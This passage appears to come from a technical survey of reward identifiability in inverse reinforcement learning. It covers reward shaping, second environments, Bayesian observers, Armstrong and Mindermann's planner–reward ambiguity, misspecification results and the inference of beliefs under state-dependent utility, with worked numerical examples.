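Setting v to zero everywhere gives a simple member of the family, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it, divided by β. An agent with this reward has no aims beyond its next action and gets the most reward for doing what it usually does. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator, since it fits any behaviour perfectly. It is still a serious alternative explanation when inferring intentions, because we cannot prove from a softmax policy in a single environment, however purposeful it looks, that the agent cares where its actions lead.

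### Going left, or going to X

In a small example with γ = 1 and β = 1, an agent goes left to X or right to Y, and then the episode ends. One agent, the outcome-seeker, is rewarded only for where it ends up, with 2 at X and 1 at Y. Another, the left-goer, doesn't care where it ends up but gets 2 for the act of going left and 1 for going right. Both choose left with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Shaping with h equal to 2 at X, 1 at Y and 0 elsewhere turns the outcome-seeker's rewards into the left-goer's.

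If the destinations are swapped so that left leads to Y, the outcome-seeker goes left with probability 0.27, while the left-goer still goes left with probability 0.73.

An agent can also value both the act and the outcome. Let a be the extra reward for the act of going left, and o the extra worth of X over Y. The original choices show only that a + o = 1, so after the swap, the difference in value between left and right, a − o, could be any number.

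| Extra reward for going left (a) | Extra worth of X (o) | P(left), original | P(left), swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

The agent in the last row dislikes going left but badly wants X. Unless the observer assumes something about the rewards, the agent's original choices don't rule out any behaviour after the swap.

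### Assumptions that settle the reward

The most common remedy in economics is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is known, which supplies the one missing number per state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction, in which the action with the known reward is quitting. Quitting has a reward of zero and ends the decision process.

Suppose that β and γ are both 1, that 10 per cent of readers quit before episode 5, and that 20 per cent of those who remain quit before episode 6. Because quitting is worth zero, the softmax rule gives the value of each point in the story as minus the logarithm of the share of readers who quit there, which is 1.61 before episode 6. Before episode 5, readers go on nine times as often as they quit, so going on is worth log 9, or 2.20. Subtracting the 1.61 they expect from the rest of the story leaves 0.59 as the reward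 for reading episode 5.

Kang writes that such an assumption is a normalization and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". They are answering slightly different questions. Whatever the policy in the observed environment, some reward function that satisfies the assumption explains it, so the assumption rules out no behaviour there. But if the assumption is false, the estimated rewards are wrong, and predictions for other environments may be wrong too. If quitting before episode 6 brought a relief worth 1, the true reward for reading episode 5 would be −0.41, and the quitting rates would be the same. The assumption is easier to defend for quitting a story than for most actions, whose reward is not obviously zero.

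Another approach is to assume that rewards depend only on the state, which rules out the left-goer. This assumption can also help in practice. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged walker. A program trained only to match the original behaviour failed completely. The walker developed a new crawling gait with a reward learned by a method that tries to separate reward from shaping. However, Kang shows that the guarantee behind this method holds only when rewards depend on the state alone, each action has only one possible outcome, the states are suitably connected and training reaches an exact optimum.

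Even state-only rewards can be ambiguous. Suppose a woman's days alternate between work and leisure whatever she does. If we add c to the reward for every working day and subtract c/γ from the reward for every day off, where γ is the discount factor, the changes cancel over each working day and the day off that follows. Her behaviour therefore can't reveal how much she prefers days off. Cao and colleagues prove that, when actions have deterministic outcomes, state-only rewards are identifiable up to an added constant exactly when the environment has no such pattern.

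A modeller can also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, so that only the weights are unknown. Identifying them requires fewer weights than free numbers in the policy, but that isn't enough. In the left-right example, "goes left" and "reaches X" are two features with two weights, but they always occur together, so the choices determine only the sum of the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for rewards of this kind, the squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observed trajectories. Their measure counts errors more heavily the more they affect behaviour, so it would ignore an error that moved weight from "reaches X" to "goes left". The fast rate therefore doesn't help determine which of the two the agent cares about.

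Simplicity is another possible guide. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that may change over time. This makes the ambiguity much worse, because the observer now lacks one number per state at every step, or 200 numbers for 10 states and 20 steps. They give an algorithm that provably finds a reward function that fits the policy with the fewest possible changes. The agent's real rewards may still change more often.

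Some methods make such assumptions implicitly. An early algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning chose the reward that made the observed behaviour outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. Rawat and Rust note that this amounts to picking the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards with many zeros.

Deadlines can help an observer identify an agent's rewards with less guessing about their form. Suppose the rewards stay the same from day to day, and the observer knows what the final state is worth to the agent. The agent's choices on the last day depend only on that day's rewards and the value of the final state, while its earlier choices also depend on the value of the days still to come. Comparing these choices lets the observer separate present rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the rewards up to a constant if the agent has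 enough time and its actions can take it through the states in sufficiently varied ways. In one of their examples, with three states, seven periods are enough.

### A second environment

Cao and colleagues' best-known result concerns an agent observed in two environments. In the left-right example, the original choices give a + o = 1. If the agent goes left with probability 0.27 after the swap, then a − o = −1. The only solution to both equations is a = 0 and o = 1, so the agent is an outcome-seeker.

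Their general condition is that the two environments be "value-distinguishing", meaning that the only shaping that can hide the true reward in both is adding a constant. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 30 equations and 20 unknowns, so most pairs of environments that differ substantially should qualify. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how identification fails. If one shaping in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same altered reward, the observer can't tell that reward from the true one. For example, a longer corridor between the junction and X and Y would change the environment but, with γ = 1 and no penalty for walking, would leave a + o = 1 as the only equation.

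A difference in discount factor, like a difference in layout, can help distinguish the outcome-seeker from the left-goer. If γ were 0.5, the outcome-seeker would go left with probability 0.62, because X and Y come one step later, while the left-goer would still go left with probability 0.73. To use this difference, the observer has to know both discount factors and be sure that the rewards are otherwise the same.

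The result assumes unlimited data. With limited data, environments that differ only slightly are of little use. Suppose that in the second environment, left leads to X nine times out of ten and to Y otherwise, and right does the reverse. The choices there reveal a + 0.8 × o. Subtracting this from a + o leaves 0.2 × o, so an error of 0.1 in the estimate of either sum becomes an error of 0.5 in the estimated worth of X.

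The agent must also want the same things in both places. If an observer swaps the destinations and the agent switches direction, the observer could suppose that the agent's tastes changed at the same moment. This seems implausible for a mouse in a maze, but more plausible for a person who has moved to another country.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on the two-environment result. Rawat and Rust report that it also gives a condition on the observed environments under which rewards learned there will predict behaviour in new ones, even if the observer has not fully identified the reward.

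### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability comes from how the reward is written down. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so Amin and Singh treat them as the same incentives in different units. Under this heading they also include the possibility that the agent is indifferent to everything, which no experiment can rule out if agents simply do whatever is optimal. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any observed so far.

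The unidentifiability between the outcome-seeker and the left-goer is experimental, because the swap separates them. The trade-off between β and the reward scale is representational as long as both stay fixed, because no change of environment can resolve it. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves behaviour unchanged, but only if the agent still receives the constant after it has finished. Otherwise, if 2 is added to each step, an agent whose reward was −1 per step until it reached its goal would get +1 per step and prefer to keep walking.

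Amin and Singh assume that rewards depend only on the state and that the agent always acts optimally. They prove that an experimenter who can choose any environment, as when a psychologist rearranges a mouse's maze, can remove experimental unidentifiability with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. When the choice of environments is limited, picking the most informative one each time performs nearly as well as the best possible plan.

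Other agents can be the part of the environment that needs to change. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider rangers who want to learn what a poacher wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rangers always split their time equally between two waterholes, and the poacher goes to the eastern one 73 per cent of the time. With β = 1, he values the eastern waterhole 1 unit more than the other. But the risk of meeting a ranger is the same at both, so the rangers can't tell from his choices how much he minds it. If all the rangers moved east, a poacher who didn't mind meeting them would still go there 73 per cent of the time, while one who lost 3 units of value by meeting them would go there 12 per cent of the time.

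Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, watching the response to one fixed strategy is not enough to plan well, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm varies the strategy to learn from the responses. The loss from planning with its estimated rewards falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of interactions. The proof assumes that the poacher responds to each patrol as it comes. A poacher who realised that the rangers were experimenting might behave differently to mislead them.

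### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Some questions have the same answer for every reward in the family, so the observer need not choose a reward to answer them. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this is true of the difference in value between any two policies, provided the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. Shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, which cancels when we subtract. The observer can therefore calculate the difference correctly even with the trivial reward, the logarithm of how often the agent takes each action.

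They also show that the observer can predict what the agent will do if some options disappear. Suppose the left-right example has a third path, leading to Z, which is worth 0. The agent goes left with probability 0.67, right with 0.24 and to Z with 0.09. If someone closes the left path, the agent will go right with probability 0.73, whether it cares about the destinations or the acts.

The same algebra applies when the rewards change by a known amount. If going left now incurs a fine that the agent values at 1 unit, both the outcome-seeker and the left-goer will choose left half the time. But the observer has to know what the fine is worth in the agent's own units. Because β and reward scale trade off, she can't convert money into those units unless she has seen how the agent responds to money.

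Predictions of an agent's behaviour generally fail when its actions start to lead somewhere else or when it becomes more or less patient. It is therefore much safer to predict what the agent will do after a road is closed than after one is rerouted.

### What a Bayesian observer ends up believing

A Bayesian observer never has to declare the reward unidentifiable, because she always has a posterior. What she can learn follows from the fact, which Kang states, that rewards producing the same policy give the data the same distribution. Write φ for the part of the reward that affects the data, such as the sum a + o, and ψ for the rest, such as how the sum divides between a and o. The likelihood depends only on φ, so

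P(φ, ψ | data) ∝ P(data | φ) × P(φ) × P(ψ | φ)

The last factor has no data in it. Dividing by the posterior for φ gives

P(ψ | φ, data) = P(ψ | φ)

The data update what the observer believes about φ. Her beliefs about ψ, for any given φ, stay exactly where the prior put them.

Suppose she starts out 80 per cent confident that the agent is an outcome-seeker and 20 per cent that it is a left-goer, with the rewards given above. However many choices she observes in the original environment, her confidence stays the same, so her best prediction for the swapped environment remains a 36 per cent chance of going left (0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.73).

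The case is less obvious when the prior links φ and ψ, because the overall probability of ψ can then change. Suppose an observer thinks the agent is equally likely to have a mild preference for left (choosing it with probability 0.73) or a strong one (0.95). She also thinks that 80 per cent of agents with a mild preference are outcome-seekers, but only 30 per cent of those with a strong one, perhaps because strong preferences are usually habits. Her probability that the agent is an outcome-seeker starts at 55 per cent and rises to 80 per cent after many choices, of which 73 per cent are to the left. The choices showed her only that the preference is mild, not what the agent cares about. The probability rose because she had already assumed that agents with mild preferences are more likely to be outcome-seekers.

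A prior spread over many possible rewards gives the same result. Let a and o have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Once the observer knows that a + o = 1, her estimate of o is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The standard deviation has fallen from 1, but it will never fall further. A program that reported only the best estimate, 0.5, would describe an agent that cares equally about the act and the outcome, because the prior is symmetric in a and o.

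### Pooling many agents

Learning from other people does not necessarily let a hierarchical model solve this problem. Knowledge of the population helped in the earlier example of the two goals only because each visit showed which goal the agent had chosen.

Suppose instead that the observer watches 1,000 agents, all in the original left-right environment, and each goes left 73 per cent of the time. The likelihood is a product of 1,000 factors, one for each agent, and each factor depends only on that agent's φ, so ψ can enter only through the prior. If the observer began by treating every possible share of outcome-seekers as equally probable, she will learn very precisely how strongly people in this population prefer left, but nothing about how many of them care about X.

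The hierarchy does help if some of the agents face a different environment. Suppose 100 of them meet the swapped version and go left 36 per cent of the time. If everyone is either an outcome-seeker or a left-goer, about 80 per cent must be outcome-seekers. The model can then apply that figure to the other 900, although their own choices provide no evidence for it. This assumes the two groups are alike. If the 100 had sought out the swapped environment because they cared about X, the figure would be too high for the other 900, and their choices could not reveal the mistake.

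## Proofs about agents whose rationality is unknown

The proofs about rational agents assume that the observer knows the planner, usually softmax choice with a positive β. Real people procrastinate, forget things and misjudge odds, so the observer has to work out how they plan as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn from behaviour when both are unknown, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

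Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner p be any function that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so π = p(R). The observer sees only π. They assume that she already knows it perfectly, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so she has nothing left to learn by watching. They call a pair (p, R) compatible if p(R) = π.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever the reward is.

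Suppose a man walks to the same café every morning. He may want coffee and plan well, or he may want to stay in bed but have a planner that sends him to the café regardless. His behaviour is compatible with every possible reward, and it rules out only the planners that would never produce it for any reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three compatible pairs, which they call degenerate. Each exists for any deterministic policy.

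| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the man |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | He wants nothing and goes to the café anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does in each state, 0 for anything else | Each step is exactly what he wants, and he never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does in each state, 0 for anything else | Each step is the worst one available to him, and he is always mistaken |

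The greedy pair resembles the trivial reward in the previous section. All three pairs predict the same walk, and the same detour if the road is closed, but they have different implications for whether he would be better off if someone stopped him. Under the greedy pair, none of his actions counts as a mistake, even walking past the café in a daydream.

### Reversing the signs in softmax choice

The anti-greedy pair has a counterpart in the softmax model. Suppose the café is worth 2 to a man, staying at home is worth 1, and β = 1. He goes out with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73. Now suppose that for a second man the café is worth −2, home is worth −1, and β = −1. The products of β and value are still 2 and 1, so he also goes out with probability 0.73. He would rather be at home, but his negative β means he tends to choose what he likes less.

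The same holds for a series of choices if the agent foresees how it will choose later. In that version of the softmax model, the value of a state is

V(s) = (1/β) × log [sum over a of exp(β × Q(s,a))]

Changing the signs of both β and R changes the sign of every Q and every V, so β × Q stays the same for every action in every state. This symmetry would not be exact for an agent that chose badly today but expected to choose well tomorrow.

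An agent and its reversed twin behave alike in every environment, so a second environment can't distinguish them as it did the outcome-seeker and the left-goer. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of unidentifiability to Amin and Singh's two, one that may remain however many environments we observe.

By Bayes' rule, the odds between a pair and its reversal stay at their prior value. The models described earlier avoid this problem by assigning zero prior probability to negative values of β. This assumption is sensible for people walking to a café, but it isn't inferred from their actions.

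### What a wrong choice could cost

Suppose someone wants to act on the man's behalf without knowing his reward. Regret is how much less reward a course of action earns than the best one would. Armstrong and Mindermann use the bound

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

where π is now the helper's policy. Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst thing anyone could have done under any reward.

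The proof comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that receive false readings of their reward. The proof pairs each reward function with its reversal, so that whatever a policy gains under one it loses under the other. Suppose the helper takes the man to the café with probability q and keeps him at home otherwise. If the café is worth 1 to him and home is worth 0, the regret is 1 − q. If the values are reversed, the regret is q. The larger of the two is always at least 0.5, which is half the worst possible regret.

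NeurIPS accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in 2018, but one reviewer objected that this part added little to the earlier theorem. The bound also covers only the worst case. A helper who is 99 per cent sure that the man prefers the café, and takes him there, has an expected regret of 0.01. The theorem shows that observing the man could not have justified that confidence without some assumption about his planner, but it doesn't show that 99 per cent is too high.

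### Whether simplicity can choose between the pairs

Results like these usually matter little once we assume that simpler hypotheses are more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this assumption is not enough here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object.

Suppose the shortest program for the man's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. A program for any compatible pair of planner and reward becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. If that instruction takes 100 bits, a program for a compatible pair must be at least 999,900 bits long.

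We can also build pairs from the policy. We get the indifferent pair by adding "follow this policy whatever the reward" and a reward of zero, and the greedy pair by adding the reward "1 if the policy would do this, otherwise 0" and an instruction to pick the highest number. If these additions take at most 100 bits, the degenerate pairs are at most 1,000,100 bits long, within 200 bits of the shortest possible compatible pair. Reversing a pair is even easier because it takes only two minus signs.

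These steps don't all have the same standing:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward is compatible with every policy | Theorem |
| No helper can guarantee less than half the worst regret | Theorem |
| The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair | Theorem, for languages in which the conversions add at most c bits |
| A pair and its reversal are within c bits of each other | Theorem, on the same condition |
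| Ordinary programming languages meet the condition with a small c | Semi-formal argument |
| The pair that people would find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones | Informal conjecture |

The last line matters because a pair that is nearly as simple as another can still be much less probable. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so a pair that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less probable. If the reasonable pair were the shortest way of generating the man's behaviour, the degenerate pairs would contain it plus a few extra instructions, and the prior would favour the reasonable pair.

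One of Armstrong and Mindermann's three reasons for thinking otherwise is that human bias is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of this effect for each product and person. However, the policy already specifies what each person would pay, so the policy must be complicated too.

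A better reason is that the policy doesn't determine which part of the price is bias and which is taste, and people disagree about such things. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices in a gambling problem were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition therefore seems to contain information about whoever made it. This makes the conjecture plausible, but one of the decompositions people find reasonable could still be the shortest.

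The remaining reason is that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple method without finding one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this indicative but not a proof. One NeurIPS reviewer thought the central claim was probably true but wanted more rigorous support, and raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation. Another complained that the paper contained no human data.

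The argument about reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture. The simplicity prior's preference between the original pair and the reversed pair comes from the language used to describe them. If the two minus signs take ten bits, the prior makes the reversed pair about 1,000 times less probable. In a language that describes agents as minimising losses, the reversed pair is the one that needs no minus signs, so the prior favours it instead.

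### Other priors and other evidence

Dependence on language also weakens Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, as they acknowledge. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable pair is written "0" and every other pair has an extremely long description. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The reviewer who wanted more rigour also pointed out that if c is large, very many pairs count as among the simplest.

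A prior could penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but this doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy pair is slower because it has to run the policy once for every available action. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that it can be almost as fast if the planner can read the reward program and recognise that it contains the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or the reward alone, fails because each degenerate pair puts nearly all its complexity into one of them. Requiring the two to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but allows others that copy one of them in half of the states and another in the rest.

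Evolution might supply a better prior. A comment on Armstrong's *reward learning summary* proposes favouring planners that would earn a high average reward on randomly chosen reward functions. For a choice between options worth 1 and 0, softmax choice with β = 1 earns 0.73 on average, an indifferent planner earns 0.50, and softmax choice with β = −1 earns 0.27. A prior proportional to exp(10 × average reward), for example, would favour β = 1 over β = −1 by about 100 to 1.

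This would break the tie, but evolution probably doesn't justify it. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so an animal that enjoyed hunger and always chose what it disliked would eat as much as any other and leave as many offspring. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a related proposal to treat biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved. They reply that this would be extremely hard to do and wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly what evolution optimizes for.

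Limits on computation are more useful when a modeller states them exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers an agent that weighs the cost of attention against the gain from choosing better. The paper gives linear inequalities that hold exactly when the agent's choices across several environments are consistent with this model. The inequalities yield a set of possible rewards and attention costs, so both are partially identified. Choices that violate the inequalities would refute the model, but choices that satisfy them would not confirm it, since other planners could produce the same choices.

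An observer can also assume the reward and infer the planner. Rawat and Rust give the example of a tennis server, who presumably gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given that reward and some restrictions on the form of the server's beliefs, economists can estimate what the server believes about the chances of each serve. This works because hardly anyone doubts that tennis players want to win, but it would be much harder to choose a reward for the man on his way to the café.

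The assumption that an observer knows the policy completely is also unrealistic, and without it she has less data and can exclude fewer planner-reward pairs. Asking the man doesn't solve the problem, because his answer is another action. If he says that he goes to the café out of habit and wishes he didn't, then for every reward there is some planner that produces that statement. To infer his reward from what he says, she has to assume that he is honest and knows himself.

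### Whether the missing assumption is normative

People judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and compare the problem to Hume's argument that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is". Agreement is evidence that people share such assumptions, but the assumptions could be false.

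*Normative assumptions need not be complex* uses "normative" for anything that distinguishes between compatible pairs, including a prior, an assumption of full rationality, or a method that examines the agent's internal workings. Some of these are ordinary empirical claims, such as that people who walk somewhere every day rarely hate being there. They are normative only in the sense that the policy doesn't establish them.

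Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows how internal evidence could help. Alice calls Bob's bet with a full house that only one possible hand could beat. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the winning hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. We would still have to establish that a variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance.

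For some agents, a short procedure would be enough to identify the reward. Armstrong describes one that searches an agent's code for a part that assigns numbers to histories and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If it finds both, and a guarantee that the agent acts by running the second part on the first, it returns the first part as the reward. The procedure can be far simpler than the reward it finds. What such an agent wants seems to be an empirical question. Armstrong expects the same procedure to find nothing in a human brain.

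Other agents are harder to interpret even when we know everything about how they work. Armstrong imagines a machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the switch is pressed again. Perhaps it wants to press the first button and the switch overrides it, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it. Or perhaps the switch changes which button it enjoys. The complete algorithm fits all three descriptions. *Learning values, or defining them?* compares such questions to asking who won a football match when we already know everything relevant and there is no further fact to discover.

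Whether the assumption must be normative therefore depends on the agent. If one thing in a person's brain functions as a reward, evidence about the brain could in principle show what the person wants. If several things could qualify as the reward, such as a craving and a considered wish to resist it, someone has to decide which one counts, and more data about the brain may not show which one to choose.

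### Planners that are only slightly wrong

In practice, modellers choose a planner and hope that it is close enough to the agent's own. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes in this choice are harmless. They suppose that the observer has unlimited data but is wrong about how the agent produces its policy. They then ask whether the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one or, as a weaker requirement, makes the same policies optimal.

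A wrong but positive value of β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred rewards. This is the only error under which the softmax model still recovers the whole ranking. A value with the wrong sign would reverse the ranking, but the theorem excludes this case by assuming that β is not negative.

If only the optimal policies have to be inferred correctly, the softmax model works for a much wider range of agents. The agent only has to take every action sometimes and the best one most often. Suppose a café is worth 3 to a man, a bakery 2 and a park 0, and he goes to the café 60 per cent of the time and to each of the others 20 per cent. An observer using the softmax model will infer correctly that he likes the café best, but wrongly that he likes the bakery and the park equally.

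An observer who assumes the agent always acts optimally lacks this protection. If she sees this man visit all three places, she has to conclude that he is indifferent between them. Skalse and Abate prove that the assumption of optimality tolerates no error, even by the less demanding standard.

All the standard models are sensitive to errors about the discount factor or about where actions lead. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even when such an error is small, the inferred reward may not rank policies similarly to the true one. Skalse and Abate had expected in 2022 that it would. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, there is some true reward for which the observer infers a reward at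 a distance of about 0.5 or more, which means the two are nearly unrelated.

In an example with invented numbers, cooking this evening takes effort that a woman values at −89 and gives her a lunch tomorrow worth 100. Her discount factor is 0.90, so cooking is worth 90 − 89 = 1 more than not cooking, and with β = 1 she cooks on 73 per cent of evenings. An observer knows what the lunch is worth to her but thinks her discount factor is 0.92. To explain the same 73 per cent, he must infer that she values the effort at −91. If he later learns the correct discount factor but keeps his estimate of the effort, he will calculate that cooking is worth 90 − 91 = −1 and that she would be better off not cooking.

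Small errors in the observed policy can matter just as much. If a man with β = 1 values going to the café only 0.01 more than staying at home, he goes there 50.25 per cent of the time. An observer who records 49.75 per cent will infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals are possible for any planner whose policy changes smoothly with the reward.

| The softmax observer's error | What is guaranteed about the inferred reward |
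|---|---|
| Wrong β, but still positive | The same ranking of all policies |
| Wrong choice rule, but the best action is the most common and no action is impossible | The same optimal policies |
| Slightly wrong action probabilities | Nothing |
| Slightly wrong discount factor | Nothing |
| Slightly wrong account of where actions lead | Nothing |

These are worst cases, and both illustrations depend on a close balance. If the woman's effort were worth −50, the observer would infer −52, and cooking would still clearly be worthwhile. In a later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite an empirical study in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models led to smaller ones. Improving the planner can therefore often help, though no theorem guarantees it.

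Restricting the possible rewards can also help, provided the true reward is among those the modeller allows. If the agent gets a reward from only one kind of event, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal, and an error in it does less harm. Skalse and Abate leave open whether similar results hold for planners with hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to what happens very soon. Psychologists often find that it describes people better than a constant discount factor does.

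*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis to the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. It examines which actions an agent might take in a changed environment, given all the sets of beliefs and rewards that fit its past behaviour, rather than trying to pick out one set. This gives an observer a range of possible actions, and the observer can still make a firm prediction when every set that fits leads to the same action.

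## Beliefs and desires: results from choice theory and philosophy

Suppose an observer knows that an agent is perfectly rational, and so knows its planner, but doesn't know what it believes. Economists usually try to infer beliefs from bets. Most people want money, and betting on an event normally doesn't change whether it happens, so someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than if it's sunny presumably thinks rain is more likely.

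The standard theory of rational choice holds that people maximise expected utility. The utility u(s, x) is how much an agent values getting x if the state of the world turns out to be s, and p(s) is the probability she gives to that state. The expected utility of an option is

sum over s of p(s) × u(s, x)

Expected utility depends on probability and utility only through their product in each state. This makes it hard to infer the two separately from an agent's choices when utility is state-dependent, meaning that the same amount of money is worth more to the agent in some states than in others.

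### Two traders and the rain

Suppose a street trader thinks there is a 1/2 chance of rain tomorrow. Rain would cost her a day's sales, so an extra pound would be worth twice as much to her then. Someone offers her a £2 ticket that pays £3 if it rains, which would leave her £1 better off if it rains and £2 worse off if it doesn't. Her expected gain in utility is 1/2 × 2 × 1 − 1/2 × 1 × 2 = 0, so she doesn't mind whether she buys it.

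Another trader thinks the chance of rain is 2/3, and money is worth the same to him in any weather. His expected gain is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2, which is also 0. The two traders will agree about every other bet on the weather, because each gives a pound in the rain twice the weight of a pound in dry weather.

There is nothing special about 1/2 and 2/3. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general form. For any other probabilities q that don't rule out a state the agent thinks possible,

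p(s) × u(s, x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s) × u(s, x)]

The right-hand side describes an agent with beliefs q and suitably adjusted utilities who makes exactly the same choices. There was a similar trade-off between beliefs and desires in the food-truck experiment.

Watching the traders react to new evidence doesn't help. Suppose they both see a dark cloud of a kind seen on 80 per cent of rainy mornings and 20 per cent of dry ones. Her odds on rain go from 1 to 1 up to 4 to 1, and his from 2 to 1 up to 8 to 1. Since money is worth twice as much to her in the rain as in the dry, both now give a pound in the rain eight times the weight of a pound in the dry, and they still agree about every bet. However, she had thought the cloud 50 per cent likely to appear and he had thought it 60 per cent likely, and one of the solutions below relies on a difference of this kind.

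We can use either description to predict more of her bets on the weather, but the choice matters if we want to use her opinion as a forecast or predict what she will do when money isn't at stake.

### How Ramsey and Savage recovered beliefs

Frank Ramsey's method, published in 1931, starts by finding an event that a person considers as likely as not. Suppose a man is indifferent between a bet that pays £10 if a coin lands heads and one that pays £10 if it lands tails, where a losing bet pays nothing. Ramsey would conclude that the man thinks heads and tails equally likely. The man's choices among even-odds gambles on the coin then give a scale for his utilities, which Ramsey can use to infer his other probabilities from his other bets.

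The first step already depends on the assumption. As Baccelli points out, the man would be just as indifferent if he thought heads had a probability of 1/3 and a prize were worth twice as much to him after heads, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. Ramsey required the event to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the man doesn't care about it for its own sake. This is reasonable for a coin, but it assumes that the problem is absent, and the man's bets don't confirm this.

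Leonard Savage's 1954 method does not need a neutral event. If someone would rather bet on one event than on another for the same prize, Savage infers that they consider the first event more probable. This inference requires the person's choices to satisfy several postulates. The third requires, roughly, that someone who prefers one outcome to another still prefers it given any event that matters to their choices. The fourth requires that the size of the prize not affect which event they bet on. Savage proved that if all the postulates hold, exactly one set of probabilities fits the choices, provided that utility is the same in every state, which the postulates don't imply.

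*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) shows how inferring beliefs from bets can go wrong, using a case that Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith may be a surgeon, so his wife would like to know what he thinks of her chances, and a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. If she lives, $x is worth x to him. The table shows four ways he might react if she dies.

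| If she dies, he would | Worth of $x to him then | His real probability that she dies | What Savage's method concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become more cautious | √x | 1/2 | Nothing, because his bets are inconsistent |
| Renounce worldly things | −x | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Stop caring about anything | The same for every x | 1/2 | Her death has probability 0 |
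| Enjoy everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | Her death has probability 1/3 |

In the first case, he might have to choose between a bet on her death and a bet on something that has a probability of 10 per cent and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of $100, the first bet is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him and the second is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the second. With a prize of $9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers the first. This reversal violates the fourth postulate, and the ascetic Mr Smith violates the third, so in both cases the decision theorist at least finds out that the method has failed.

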